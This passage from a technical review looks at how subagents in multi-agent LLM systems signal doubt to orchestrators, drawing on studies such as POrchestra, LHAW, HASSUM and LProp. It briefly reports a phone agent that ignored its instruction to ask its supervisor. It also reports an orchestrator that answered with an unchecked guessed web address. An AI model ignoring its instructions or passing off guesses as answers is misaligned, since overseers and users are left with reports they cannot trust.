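| Medical | Stated confidence | 0.672 | 0.704 | 0.720 |
| Medical | Probability of the text | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.772 |
| Medical | Entropy of the tokens | 0.725 | 0.780 | 0.788 |

On arithmetic, the formula did not improve the AUROC of stated confidence, but it raised the AUROC of signals based on token probabilities by more than 0.1. With the smallest model in a chain, even token probabilities were misleading. The formula's AUROC on arithmetic was then 0.38, so it rated wrong answers as safer than right ones more often than not.

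As tested, the methods of Zhao, Duan and Zhang and their colleagues all need token probabilities, which some model providers withhold. The formula can instead run on a model's stated confidence, which is available from any model but gave the weakest results in the table.

The trained model makes up for a poor signal by reading the messages, but it has to be trained on runs with known answers, and what it learns may not carry over to other tasks. When Ganguly and colleagues tested it on a set of questions it hadn't trained on, its score was statistically indistinguishable from the formula's in seven of nine comparisons. Each method did better in one of the other two.

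A developer could also base local uncertainty on how often similar past reports were wrong. If 40% of past reports with a failed page load were wrong, the fourth subagent would start at 0.4 instead of 0.05, and the estimated risk for the subsidy table would rise from 0.23 to 0.51. Neither multi-agent study tested this, and none of their benchmarks involves searching the live web, where pages fail to load.

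## Letting subagents pause and ask

A risk estimate can help an orchestrator decide which reports to distrust, but only after the subagents have finished. The fourth heat pump subagent had two error messages in its context long before it wrote its paragraph. If it had stopped then and asked what to do, the orchestrator might have sent it to a better source, and its report would not have needed to convey that doubt.

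In the usual design, a subagent can't ask a question until it submits its report. A new subagent sent to fix the problem may then run into the same blocked page, as in the experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues. A subagent that can pause sends its question, waits, and continues with the answer and everything it has already read.

### What current products and protocols allow

Claude Code has a tool that lets the main agent ask the user a question. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software removes this tool from every ordinary subagent, even if the developer lists it among the subagent's tools. But when a subagent needs approval to run a command, Claude Code shows the request in the main session and names the subagent. So the user may hear about a command that changes a file, but not about a ministry page that won't load.

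A subagent that runs in the background, as most do by default, can still reach the orchestrator through a tool for sending messages to other agents in the session. The orchestrator can use the same tool to correct a subagent while it works. A developer can also imitate a pause by telling the subagent to end its run with a question. The orchestrator sends an answer, and the subagent resumes with its full history, including its earlier tool results. This works for general-purpose and developer-defined subagents, but the built-in agents for exploring code and planning can finish without providing the identifier needed to resume them.

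The Agent2Agent protocol has a formal task state for an agent that needs to ask a question. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes agents that cooperate without access to each other's internal state, so one agent can't inspect another to see whether it is stuck. A protocol guide by VIPS lists six standard task states: submitted, working, input-required, completed, failed and canceled. An agent that needs information moves its task to input-required, sends a question, and continues when the reply arrives.

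*Advanced*, a page in the manual for the agent-building framework AG2, describes how a remote agent can ask a question mid-task. The question goes to the client, the program that requested the work, which collects a reply and continues the same turn. The question doesn't appear in the final response, so if the reply was a guess, someone who reads only that response won't learn that the remote agent was unsure.

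Smaller tools offer the same thing more directly. Vstorm's *Parent-Child Questions* documents a library in which a subagent can call a tool named "ask_parent" and wait for the answer. The example instructions tell the subagent not to guess and limit it to three questions per task.

Agents don't necessarily pause and ask, even when the software lets them. The phone agent that Cemri and colleagues studied had instructions to ask its supervisor but didn't.

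### How POrchestra handles a question

Feng and colleagues ran the most detailed test of mid-task questions, using a system they built called POrchestra. At each step, a subagent can use one of its tools or choose one of three communication actions.

- Submit: the subtask is complete, and the subagent returns its result.
- Revise: the subagent pauses and asks for a change to its assignment.
- Stop: the subagent abandons its current path.

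Each action sends the orchestrator a message with the same three parts. The status covers progress, uncertainty and any blockers. The request is for a change, which could be to the subgoal, background material, tools or step limit. The evidence contains the tool outputs that support the request. On web research tasks, the subagent has to quote these outputs word for word, or write "No tool output available" if there are none.

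The orchestrator can then revise the paused subagent's assignment, stop that subagent, delegate work to a new one, or finish the whole task with an answer. If it revises the assignment, the software adds the change to the subagent's log, where it appears much like a tool result, and the subagent continues from where it paused.

In one of the paper's examples, a subagent had to find the 2020 population estimate for Greenland as Wikipedia gave it on January 1, 2021. It had tools for searching and for reading web pages. It searched repeatedly, opened the current Wikipedia page, and found only figures for later years. It then paused and asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code, instructions for querying Wikipedia's revision history, and 15 more steps. The subagent's next action returned 56,081, which rounds to the correct answer of 56,000.

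A similar exchange might have solved the heat pump problem if the fourth subagent had sent the two error messages and asked for a way to open archived pages. But the Greenland subagent asked because it had nothing usable, whereas the heat pump subagent had an article with a clear figure. POrchestra's prompt suggests that subagents communicate when they meet an obstacle they can't resolve on their own, and a model could easily decide that the article had resolved it. A brief would probably need a more specific rule, such as asking before replacing an official source with another one.

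### How long a problem waits

Feng and colleagues also calculate how slowly help arrives when a subagent can't pause. Suppose the subagent runs for *H* steps, the orchestrator can act only when the run ends, and a problem is equally likely to arise at any point. The wait is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to *H* steps, so the chance that help comes within *δ* steps is *δ*/*H*. If coherent work takes at least *H*ₘᵢₙ steps, then

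P(help within *δ* steps) ≤ min(1, *δ* / *H*ₘᵢₙ)

For example, if a subagent needs at least 40 steps and a problem becomes too hard to repair after 5, help arrives in time in at most 12.5% of cases. In a 40-step run, the average wait for help is 20 steps. Shorter runs would cut the wait, but might not give the subagent enough steps to finish anything useful.

The calculation assumes that a subagent with a problem keeps working until the end of a fixed run, but it may be able to submit early and report the problem. The orchestrator then learns of it quickly, and the main loss is the subagent's working history, which software like Claude Code can restore by resuming the subagent. The bound is therefore most relevant to subagents that keep working despite a problem.

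Pausing removes the bound, but the wait then depends on how soon the subagent notices the problem. To test this, the researchers randomly took away tools while subagents were working. POrchestra recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. A missing tool is easy to notice, though. The Greenland subagent didn't ask until its 27th action, in a system where subagents get 30 steps by default. If a search returns an empty list without an error, as in the people-search service that Li, Guo and colleagues studied, the subagent may never ask.

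The orchestrator could instead check on its subagents at fixed intervals. Feng and colleagues tried this every 5, 10 and 20 steps on simulated office tasks. More frequent checks led to more recoveries and shorter delays, but they cost more and could lower overall success by interrupting work that was going well. Calling in the orchestrator only when a subagent finished or hit an error missed problems that produced no error message. Letting the subagent decide when to ask for help worked better overall than either method.

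### Results on three benchmarks

The team used Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator and tried three models as subagents: DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3 Flash itself. They compared POrchestra with up to seven other systems, including single agents and orchestrators that can adjust their plans only after a subagent returns. Scores in the table are averages over the three subagent models. "Best rival" is the other system that scored highest with each subagent model.

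| Benchmark | Tasks | Best rival | POrchestra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 165 research questions using web pages and files | 71.7% | 75.8% | 4.0 |
| GAIA2 | 128 office tasks that can change while the agent works | 43.7% | 52.4% | 8.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 100 software repairs | 74.7% | 75.7% | 1.0 |

The paper's headline average improvement of 9.1% is relative to the best rival's score. The average gain is about 4.6 percentage points.

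Most of it comes from GAIA2, where messages arrive and requirements change during the task. In one example, the agent had to book a cab only if a guest confirmed within three minutes of an email. The subagent thought the time was up, but when a message from the guest arrived, it paused to ask the orchestrator whether to read the message or stop. The orchestrator told it to check, and the guest had confirmed. A rival system sent two subagents in turn, and both concluded that no confirmation had come.

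The evidence is weaker elsewhere. On the software repairs, POrchestra fixed one more issue with each subagent model. On GAIA, which is closest to the heat pump task, it gained 7.9 points with DeepSeek-V3.2 but only about 2 points, or three to four questions, with each of the other models. The paper gives no margins of error. With 128 tasks, the gap between two systems has a standard error of about 6 points if their results are independent, so even the GAIA2 gains of 7 to 11 points could be partly luck. But those gains appeared with all three models, so they are unlikely to be entirely luck.

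The questions seem to have saved at least as much in compute costs as they added. With DeepSeek-V3.2 subagents, a GAIA2 task cost about 10 US cents, compared with 16 and 17 cents for two rival orchestrators. Messages between subagent and orchestrator made up 9% of the 10 cents. On GAIA, they made up about 35%, but the total cost was still lower than for either rival because the subagents did less work.

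### What the message has to contain

Feng and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time on GAIA2 to find out which ones mattered. First they limited what the orchestrator could change after a subagent asked a question.

| Change no longer allowed | Drop in success, in points |
|---|---|
| The subgoal | 10.2 |
| The background material | 7.8 |
| The tools | 7.1 |
| The number of steps | 6.3 |

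They then removed parts of the message, averaging two runs for each version. Success fell every time, most of all when they removed the evidence. They think the orchestrator needs the tool outputs to judge whether the subagent's account is reliable. If so, quoting what a tool returned helps more than describing doubt, which goes in the status part of the message. Liu's ledger of open questions, which hardly helped, also relied on agents' own descriptions of what they didn't know.

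Another possible explanation is that the orchestrator needs data in the evidence for its next instruction. On GAIA2, subagents were told to copy identifiers, timestamps and message texts into the evidence. Without it, the orchestrator would lose that data as well as a way to check the report, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Both explanations are reasons to include the error messages in the heat pump case. A refusal suggests trying an archived copy, while a timeout suggests trying again in a few minutes. If the subagent wrote only "I could not confirm the current figure", the orchestrator would have to guess which error had occurred.

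### Training the orchestrator on the questions

A question from a subagent may show that the orchestrator gave it a poor assignment. Feng and colleagues use this to train the orchestrator in a method they call On-Policy Orchestration Distillation.

1. After a subagent sends a message, a language model reads what the orchestrator knew when it made its decision, the decision itself, the subagent's steps since then and the message.
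2. It judges whether the decision caused the problem. If the person changed the request midway, for example, the orchestrator isn't to blame, and the method skips the case.
3. Otherwise the model writes a short hint saying what the orchestrator should have done differently.
4. The software adds the hint to the orchestrator's original context. A copy of the orchestrator's model that sees the hint acts as the teacher.
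5. Training moves the orchestrator, which doesn't see the hint, toward the teacher's choices. It also reinforces the decisions made in runs that succeeded.

The last step minimizes the sum

*L* = *L*(outcome) + *λ* *D*(*π* ‖ *π*⁺)

where *π* gives the orchestrator's probabilities for its possible outputs, *π*⁺ gives the teacher's, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart they are. The weight *λ* sets how much the hints count. Of the values tried (0, 0.5, 1 and 2), 1 worked best.

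One hint came from a task to find the postal code with the lowest property crime rate. The orchestrator already had rates for 18 of the 30 codes but left them out of the brief. The subagent looked up the other 12, found a lowest rate of 12.17, and paused because it couldn't tell whether that was the lowest overall. The orchestrator sent the missing rates, one of which was 3.44, and the task succeeded. The hint is to include known rates in the brief. A system that learned only from failed tasks would have missed it.

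Another hint is that the orchestrator shouldn't supply addresses it hasn't checked. It concerns a case in which a subagent asked for clues to find a website, and the orchestrator answered that the address was probably academic-writing.org. That turned out to be an essay-writing service, and the task later ran out of time.

The researchers trained a small orchestrator, Qwen3.5-9B, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its subagents. These are its success rates.

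| Training | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a stronger orchestrator | 72.4% | 43.8% |
| The same, plus outcomes | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| The same, plus hints | 75.8% | 46.1% |
| The same, plus both | 77.9% | 49.2% |

Adding the hints to training on outcomes raised scores by 1.8 points on GAIA (about three questions) and 3.1 points on GAIA2 (about four tasks). The gains and the test sets are small, though scores rose on both. The trained orchestrator matched the much larger Gemini 3 Flash on GAIA (77.6% with the same subagents) but not on GAIA2 (55.5%).

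The method keeps the subagents' models and communication rules fixed, so it doesn't reward them for admitting doubt or asking sooner. Feng and colleagues say strong models can often recognize when they need a change of strategy, and suggest training a general ability to ask as future work. The training in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* comes closer to rewarding doubt, but that model gave percentages and didn't ask questions. A reward for asking would also have to depend on whether the answer helped, because otherwise subagents could earn it by asking about everything.

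### Too many questions and too few

Current models differ a lot in how readily they ask. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from three benchmarks and deleted information that an agent needed, such as a threshold or the location of a file. They then ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the missing information mattered. Five models from late 2025 attempted the resulting 285 tasks three times each, with and without a tool for asking the user. A language model that knew the deleted information played the user and answered only questions about it.

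Asking questions helped, but agents rarely got back to their original scores. On MCP-Atlas, which tests agents on many different tools, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all the original tasks in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% of the altered ones without asking and 78% when it could ask. Being able to ask raised the scores of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 by 32 points on the same tasks, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions.

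On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, some models asked too few questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its runs and its success rate did not improve, though it had solved only 79% of the altered tasks, compared with 96% of the originals. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Pu and colleagues also had a model label the runs in which agents asked questions. It flagged GPT-5.2 for asking unnecessary questions in 38% of these runs and Gemini 3 Flash for asking too few in 31%. Across all models, it flagged asking too little in 26% of the runs with questions and 48% of those that failed. The most common fault was poorly constructed questions, usually because an agent combined several into one.

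A sentence about the user changed how often an agent asked questions. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 over 300 runs on MCP-Atlas. The gain is in the checkpoint score, which gives credit for partial progress and was 39.3% without questions.

| Description of the user in the prompt | Questions asked | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
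| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The 124 questions to the busy user gained about 0.13 points each. Increasing the number from 124 to 186 gained about 0.11 points per extra question, and increasing it from 186 to 266 gained only 0.03 per extra question. So the agent seems to have asked the more useful questions first. A cap like the one in Vstorm's library would limit over-asking, but it applies regardless of how useful the questions are.

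These were single agents questioning a simulated user, not subagents questioning an orchestrator. Interrupting an orchestrator is much less disruptive than interrupting a person, but the simulated user always had the deleted information, which an orchestrator often won't have.

The second difference changes when asking is worthwhile. Suppose, as in the earlier checking example, that a question costs 1 cent and an uncaught error costs 10. If the orchestrator can always settle the question, a subagent should ask whenever it is more than 10% likely to be wrong. If the orchestrator can settle only half of the questions, the threshold rises to 20%. The orchestrator can't tell a subagent what a ministry currently pays, but it can supply a tool, an earlier finding or the person's exact words. When it can do none of these, it should say so, because a guess like "academic-writing.org" is worse than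 no answer.

Only the person can settle some questions, such as whether they want the maximum subsidy or the amount their own household would get. Asking these before any subagent starts wastes the least work, since four subagents might otherwise each make a different assumption. The wording of the brief matters too. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while leaving the detail out altogether may make it easier for them to notice that something is missing.

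Running subagents in parallel puts an extra load on the orchestrator that neither study measured. POrchestra runs one subagent at a time, partly because the rival systems that did the same performed better than the one that ran them in parallel. In the heat pump case, four subagents could pause at different moments, and the orchestrator would have to read each question and its evidence while keeping track of the other three. Every message would also stay in the orchestrator's context for the rest of the task, like the transcripts in Garg's session, though a few quoted lines take up far less room.

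## Ways to attach doubt to a hand-off

When a subagent can't pause to ask a question, or the orchestrator can't answer it, the subagent still has to finish its report, and its doubt reaches the orchestrator only if the hand-off conveys it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* writes such a hand-off as a pair (*y*, *z*), where *y* is what the agent settled on, such as an answer or a search query, and *z* conveys how uncertain that choice was. The usual design sends only *y*.

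Researchers have tried four main kinds of carrier. The fourth heat pump subagent could in principle use any of them.

| Carrier | What the subagent adds to "€9,000" | What the orchestrator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence number | 0.4 | Compare it with a cutoff and check the report if it falls below |
| Hedged words | "From an old trade article, so possibly out of date" | Read the reason and choose a remedy |
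| Structured field | Failed page loads: 2. Source date: three years ago | Let a program test the values |
| Internal state | A list of numbers taken from inside the subagent's model | Feed it to a trained component that estimates the risk or revises the answer |

### What a number refers to

A confidence number takes up a few tokens, and software can act on it without a model to interpret it. But the number doesn't show why the subagent is unsure, so it doesn't show what to do next. A subagent might report 0.4 because the request was unclear and the person needs to clarify it, because two pages disagreed and the sources need checking, or because it found hardly anything and needs to search again.

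*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* gives the example of a question about where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results list two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the subagent reports only that Zimmer wrote the soundtrack and was born in Germany. If it added a confidence of 0.5, the orchestrator would know that something was doubtful, but it wouldn't know about the second composer.

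A number can also arrive unchanged and still mislead. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, a survey of how uncertainty signals move through AI systems, treat the signal as only one part of a statement:

*u* = ⟨*s*, *o*, *d*, *r*, (*a*, *c*)⟩

Suppose the subagent sends a confidence of 0.95 with its figure. The parts might change as follows.

| Part | For the subagent | For the orchestrator |
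|---|---|---|
| *s*, the signal | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| *o*, what it is about | Whether the article says €9,000 | Whether households can claim €9,000 now |
| *d*, the decision it serves | Whether to stop searching | Whether to put the figure in the table |
| *r*, where it is available | Inside the subagent | In the report |
| *a*, whose uncertainty it is | The subagent's | The subagent's |
| *c*, who acts on it | The subagent | The orchestrator |

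The 0.95 is reasonable for the claim the subagent meant but far too high for the claim the orchestrator needs.

Xia and colleagues describe a related loss, which they call structural flattening. A system attaches uncertainty to a particular element, such as a link in a graph of facts, and a later component keeps the value but not which element it belongs to. For example, the subagent might give 0.4 to "the maximum is €9,000" and 0.95 to "the installer files the application". If the software averages them into one score of about 0.68 for the report, nobody can tell which sentence to check. The remedy is to send each number with the claim it qualifies, as in "the ministry currently pays up to €9,000: 0.4".

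According to Xia and colleagues, how a signal is used also determines what it has to get right. An orchestrator that applies a fixed cutoff needs scores that mean the same thing from one task to the next, while a person needs a signal they can understand. The survey classifies existing work and includes no tests of its own, so it doesn't show how often signals lose their meaning this way.

### A number that decides the next step

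*Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* tests numerical scores that trigger an action. In its system, HASSUM, an orchestrator running on Gemini 2.0 or 2.5 Flash hands subtasks mostly to small open models. After each report, the subagent answers the same prompt four more times, and the orchestrator calculates two scores from the answers.

One is semantic entropy, which rises when the answers contradict one another. The other is semantic density,

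*D* = (1/*N*²) Σ *K*(*yᵢ*, *yⱼ*)

where *N* is the number of answers, *K* measures how close two answers are in meaning, and the sum covers every pair. Density falls when the answers are vague or scattered. The orchestrator accepts a report if density is at least 0.8 and entropy is at most 1.1. Otherwise it typically rewrites the prompt, tries another subagent or consults several at once, up to a limit on the number of rounds.

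The researchers compared HASSUM with the same system without the scores. They chose three of the nine tests because ambiguity and made-up answers are common in them, and the other six to see how far the method generalizes.

| Test | What it involves | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions with hidden steps | 70% | 78% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 19% | 41% |
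| JailbreakBench | Refusing harmful requests | 25% | 61% |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 47% | 55% |
| MuSR | Long deductions | 73% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro Law | Law exam questions | 56% | 55% |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 96% | 93% |
| MuSiQue | Joining facts from several sources | 55% | 45% |
| HotpotQA | Joining facts from several sources | 68% | 54% |

MuSiQue and HotpotQA, the benchmarks closest to a research task, had the largest losses. The scores did trigger extra rounds there, but those rounds fixed few errors and turned many correct answers into wrong ones. Most configurations ran only once, on 100 to 500 questions, so the small differences in the middle of the table mean little.

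The rule also accepts answers that disagree substantially. If five answers split two, two and one among three meanings, their entropy is 1.055, which passes. That was also the median entropy for the small subagents on StrategyQA, so at least half of their responses met the entropy condition. Stricter cutoffs improved accuracy up to a point but led to more repeated work.

Each score, used alone, made the system worse on StrategyQA than having no scores. In one run with density only, the orchestrator needed to know who founded the University of Pittsburgh, and the subagent wrongly named Andrew Mellon. That answer's density was 0.65, so the orchestrator asked again. The second answer still depended on the wrong founder, but its density was 0.803, just above the cutoff, and the orchestrator accepted it.

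With GPT-5.4 as the subagent, the average entropy fell from 0.949 to 0.058. A stronger model gives nearly the same answer each time, so the cutoffs rarely trigger a check, even when the answer is wrong. The system's accuracy was about the same as with the small models (the paper gives 78% in one place and 75% in another). The heat pump report would pass without a check for the same reason.

When the scores did trigger a check, the orchestrator often asked the same subagent nearly the same question. Including the reason for the doubt in the hand-off might have helped the orchestrator choose a better remedy.

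### Words and fields

A doubt expressed in words can include its reason as well as its strength. Any model can read the words, and the orchestrator can copy them into the final answer. Xia and colleagues distinguish messages that attach only a confidence value from those that also list unresolved assumptions and remaining unknowns. Messages with these lists would cover both the second composer and the failed page.

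Hedges are easily lost or misread, though. Liu and Cohan found that a phrase such as "probably" varies in meaning from one set of questions to another, and Kwon found that compression often removes bracketed caveats. Fields survived compression more often in Kwon's tests, and a program can read them without relying on the orchestrator to notice them.

A field in a hand-off can record only what its designer thought of, and an empty field is ambiguous. A blank "failed pages" field may mean that no page failed or that the subagent didn't fill it in. Software can avoid this ambiguity by counting the failures from the record and always writing a value, including zero. Fields for assumptions and confidence still depend on the subagent's judgment.

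*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* argues that developers should make uncertainty part of the contract between components, so that a hand-off without it counts as incomplete. Software can easily require an uncertainty field, but it can't ensure that a subagent fills it in honestly or thoughtfully.

### Reading doubt from inside the model

Before a language model produces each token, its layers calculate long lists of numbers known as hidden states. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict properties of the model's output from these numbers. *Latent uncertainty* is the part of the hidden states that reflects how uncertain a decision was, that the text doesn't fully convey, and that a later agent could use.

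The position paper describes three ways to attach doubt to a hand-off. A developer can use a probe to turn the sending model's hidden states into a risk score, which is simple but reduces them to a single number again. The developer can also convert the hidden states into a few learned vectors and add these to the receiving model's input. The most direct option is to pass part of the internal state itself.

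The paper's main experiment used Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, on HotpotQA. The model had to write a search query, read web results and answer. For each question, the researchers calculated semantic entropy from 20 answers and labeled the question uncertain if the entropy was high. They then tested how well a predictor could recover this label from different hand-offs.

| Hand-off | AUROC | Accuracy |
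|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a number | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Probes also recovered the uncertainty label directly from the hidden states. Both a linear probe and a small neural network did better with states from later layers. HotpotQA's difficulty ratings barely predicted the label, since 78% of easy questions, 82% of medium ones and 77% of hard ones counted as uncertain. An orchestrator therefore couldn't work out the subagent's uncertainty from how hard the question looked.

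The accuracy column is less impressive given that 79% of the 600 questions overall were uncertain. If the test questions had the same mix, a program that always answered "uncertain" would beat the first two hand-offs and match the third. Only the hidden states would clearly beat it, although the AUROC figures show that the other hand-offs carry some information.

The comparison also understates how well numbers can work. The labels come from semantic entropy, which is itself a number, so a hand-off containing the entropy would recover them almost perfectly. The weak result for numbers reflects the score the researchers sent, and the paper doesn't explain how they produced it. The main advantage of hidden states may be that they require less computation, because calculating the entropy takes 20 runs, while a trained probe needs only one.

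The labels show whether the subagent's answers vary, not whether they are wrong. The experiment also gave the hidden states to a predictor, whereas a real system would have an orchestrator deciding whether to check. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an orchestrator would make better decisions with the hidden states.

A separate test comes closer to that by comparing how overconfident several models were when they received another agent's output with and without an uncertainty signal. Every model was less overconfident with the signal. The paper presents this result as a chart, and its text doesn't describe the tasks, the form of the signal or how the researchers measured overconfidence. A signal that made models doubt every report equally would also reduce overconfidence, so the test would need to show that they still trusted the correct ones.

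### Carrying several answers at once

The same research group at the University of Notre Dame later built *LProp*, which sends several competing answers, each with a weight and a list of 64 numbers from the sending model's hidden states. The weights add up to 1. Four answers need about 260 numbers in total.

When new evidence arrives, a small trained component updates the weights in two steps:

*w̃ᵢ* = (1 − *α*) *bᵢ* + *α* *pᵢ*

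*wᵢ* ∝ *w̃ᵢ* exp(*ρᵢ*)

Here *bᵢ* is the weight that candidate *i* had on arrival, *pᵢ* is its probability based on the new evidence alone, and *α* sets how much the new evidence counts. The correction *ρᵢ* depends on the candidate's 64 numbers and the evidence. On yes-or-no questions, LProp sets *α* to 0 and relies on the corrections.

Suppose a subagent found both subsidy figures and sends weights of 0.6 for €9,000 and 0.4 for €6,000. The orchestrator then reads a news item about a cut, which on its own would give weights of 0.2 and 0.8. With *α* = 0.5, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6. If the correction is 0 for €9,000 and 0.5 for €6,000, the final weights are about 0.29 and 0.71, and the answer changes to €6,000.

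The paper gives a real example from a statistics question. The sending agent put 92% on a wrong option and 5% on the right one. The right option had 77% after a derivation arrived and 87% after a check of it. The researchers chose this case afterwards to illustrate the method.

The LProp experiments used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, and four sets of questions. In each test, one agent saw part of the evidence, and a second agent running on the same model received the carrier and then the rest of the evidence in stages. In all eight combinations of model and question set, LProp had the best answer score and was best at ranking its own errors. Its lead in answer score over the best rival ranged from 0.3 to 5.0 points with Qwen3-8B and from 5.8 to 12.1 points with Mistral-7B.

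Some of this lead probably comes from training. LProp was trained on between 512 and 4,096 labeled questions for each test, while the competing methods were trained only if they required it. Three of the four competing methods, including those of Zhao et al. and Duan et al., were designed to score an answer without changing it. The researchers gave each of these three one extra step to reconsider the answer.

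A second experiment is a better comparison of carriers because the questions and evidence stayed the same while the first agent's message changed. The table shows the number of correct answers with Qwen3-8B.

| What the receiver gets | BoolQ (1,000) | StrategyQA (480) | MMLU math (314) | HotpotQA (512) | Total (2,306) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 709 | 313 | 281 | 245 | 1,548 |
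| Probabilities only | 781 | 320 | 282 | 242 | 1,625 |
| Text summary of up to 128 tokens | 825 | 352 | 285 | 254 | 1,716 |
| Full carrier | 840 | 361 | 287 | 263 | 1,751 |

The full carrier did best on all four sets of questions, but the short text summary achieved 83% of the carrier's gain (168 extra correct answers against 203), a difference of 35 questions out of 2,306. Text may have been at a disadvantage, because the summary isn't among the controls the paper lists as retrained for their own kind of hand-off. Probabilities alone achieved 38% of the gain, which agrees with the earlier experiment's finding that words preserve more than a number does.

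On BoolQ with Qwen3-8B, LProp processed 578 tokens per question, compared with 1,633 for the rival that used the fewest. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the token saving was only 12%, because the model still had to process all the evidence. These counts leave out training, memory and the extra calculation on hidden states, so they don't translate directly into time or money.

Its main limitation is that the candidate answers are fixed when the first agent sends them. On HotpotQA, the first agent generated four answers, and the software merged duplicates and added an "other" category. If all four answers came from the trade article, the carrier would contain only "€9,000" and "other". Evidence of a cut could move weight to "other", raising the stated uncertainty, but LProp can't select "other", so it would still return €9,000. This may help explain why it corrected only 21 of the 267 answers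 that were wrong at first on HotpotQA.

### Confidence applied through attention

A developer can also use a confidence number to adjust the receiving model's attention to a report. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. Yoffe and colleagues tested this in debates where agents saw one another's answers, adjusting the weights on each agent's response according to that agent's confidence. They compared this method with putting the number in the prompt.

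As a simplified example, suppose an orchestrator reads three reports and would normally give each a third of its attention. If their confidences are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and the software multiplies each share by its report's confidence and rescales the total to 100%, the shares become 60%, 20% and 20%.

Scaling attention by confidence worked better than stating the confidence in the prompt. With a scaled weight, the receiving model doesn't have to work out how to use a number. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, agents could see one another's scores and still often settled on wrong answers.

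The method also performed better as the confidence estimates became more reliable. A report that was confident but wrong would get more attention than it deserves.

Yoffe and colleagues also point out that content can leak from one report into another. A language model reads from left to right, so when it processes the third agent's report, it can draw on the second agent's. Some of the second report's content then reaches the receiver through the third, even if the software has lowered the weight on the second. The order of the reports can therefore affect the result.

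Attention scaling has a further problem in an orchestrator that it doesn't have in a debate. It weakens the influence of a doubtful report without giving a reason, so the orchestrator may rely on the report less, but it can't pass the doubt on to the person unless the text also states it. If the report is the only one about a country, the orchestrator also has no other report to use.

### Carriers people can read

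Internal states keep more detail than text, but people can't read them. A developer can't tell from 64 numbers why an orchestrator rejected a report, and the person with the subsidy table can't use them at all. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* therefore recommends adding a readable summary when people need to inspect the hand-off. It also says that numbers, words and fields remain useful when the risk is simple or easy to put into words. This applies to the doubt about the heat pump figure, since "old article, official page unavailable" covers most of it.

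The harder obstacle is that an internal state is normally usable only by the model that produced it. In *LProp*, the components that read the hidden states are fitted to one model, and the carriers aren't interchangeable between models, even when both use the same answer format. Changing the model may mean retraining these components. If a developer can reach a model only through a service that returns text, or text with token probabilities, its hidden states aren't available at all.

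This rules out many existing orchestrator systems. Feng and colleagues paired a Gemini orchestrator with DeepSeek subagents, and even Anthropic's early research system used two different Claude models. An internal carrier fits best when a developer runs the same open model in both roles, as in the *LProp* experiments.

If the subagent runs on an open model, a partial workaround is to use a probe that reads its hidden states and converts them into a risk score, which an orchestrator from any maker can read. But this brings back the problems of a single number, including the need to say which claim it refers to. Attention scaling instead requires an open orchestrator, because the developer has to modify the receiving model. The subagent could be a closed service that supplies the report and a stated confidence.

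Text has neither restriction. It can also include the two error messages word for word, as POrchestra's messages do with tool outputs. But a probe may find little doubt in the hidden states of a subagent that treats the matter as settled.
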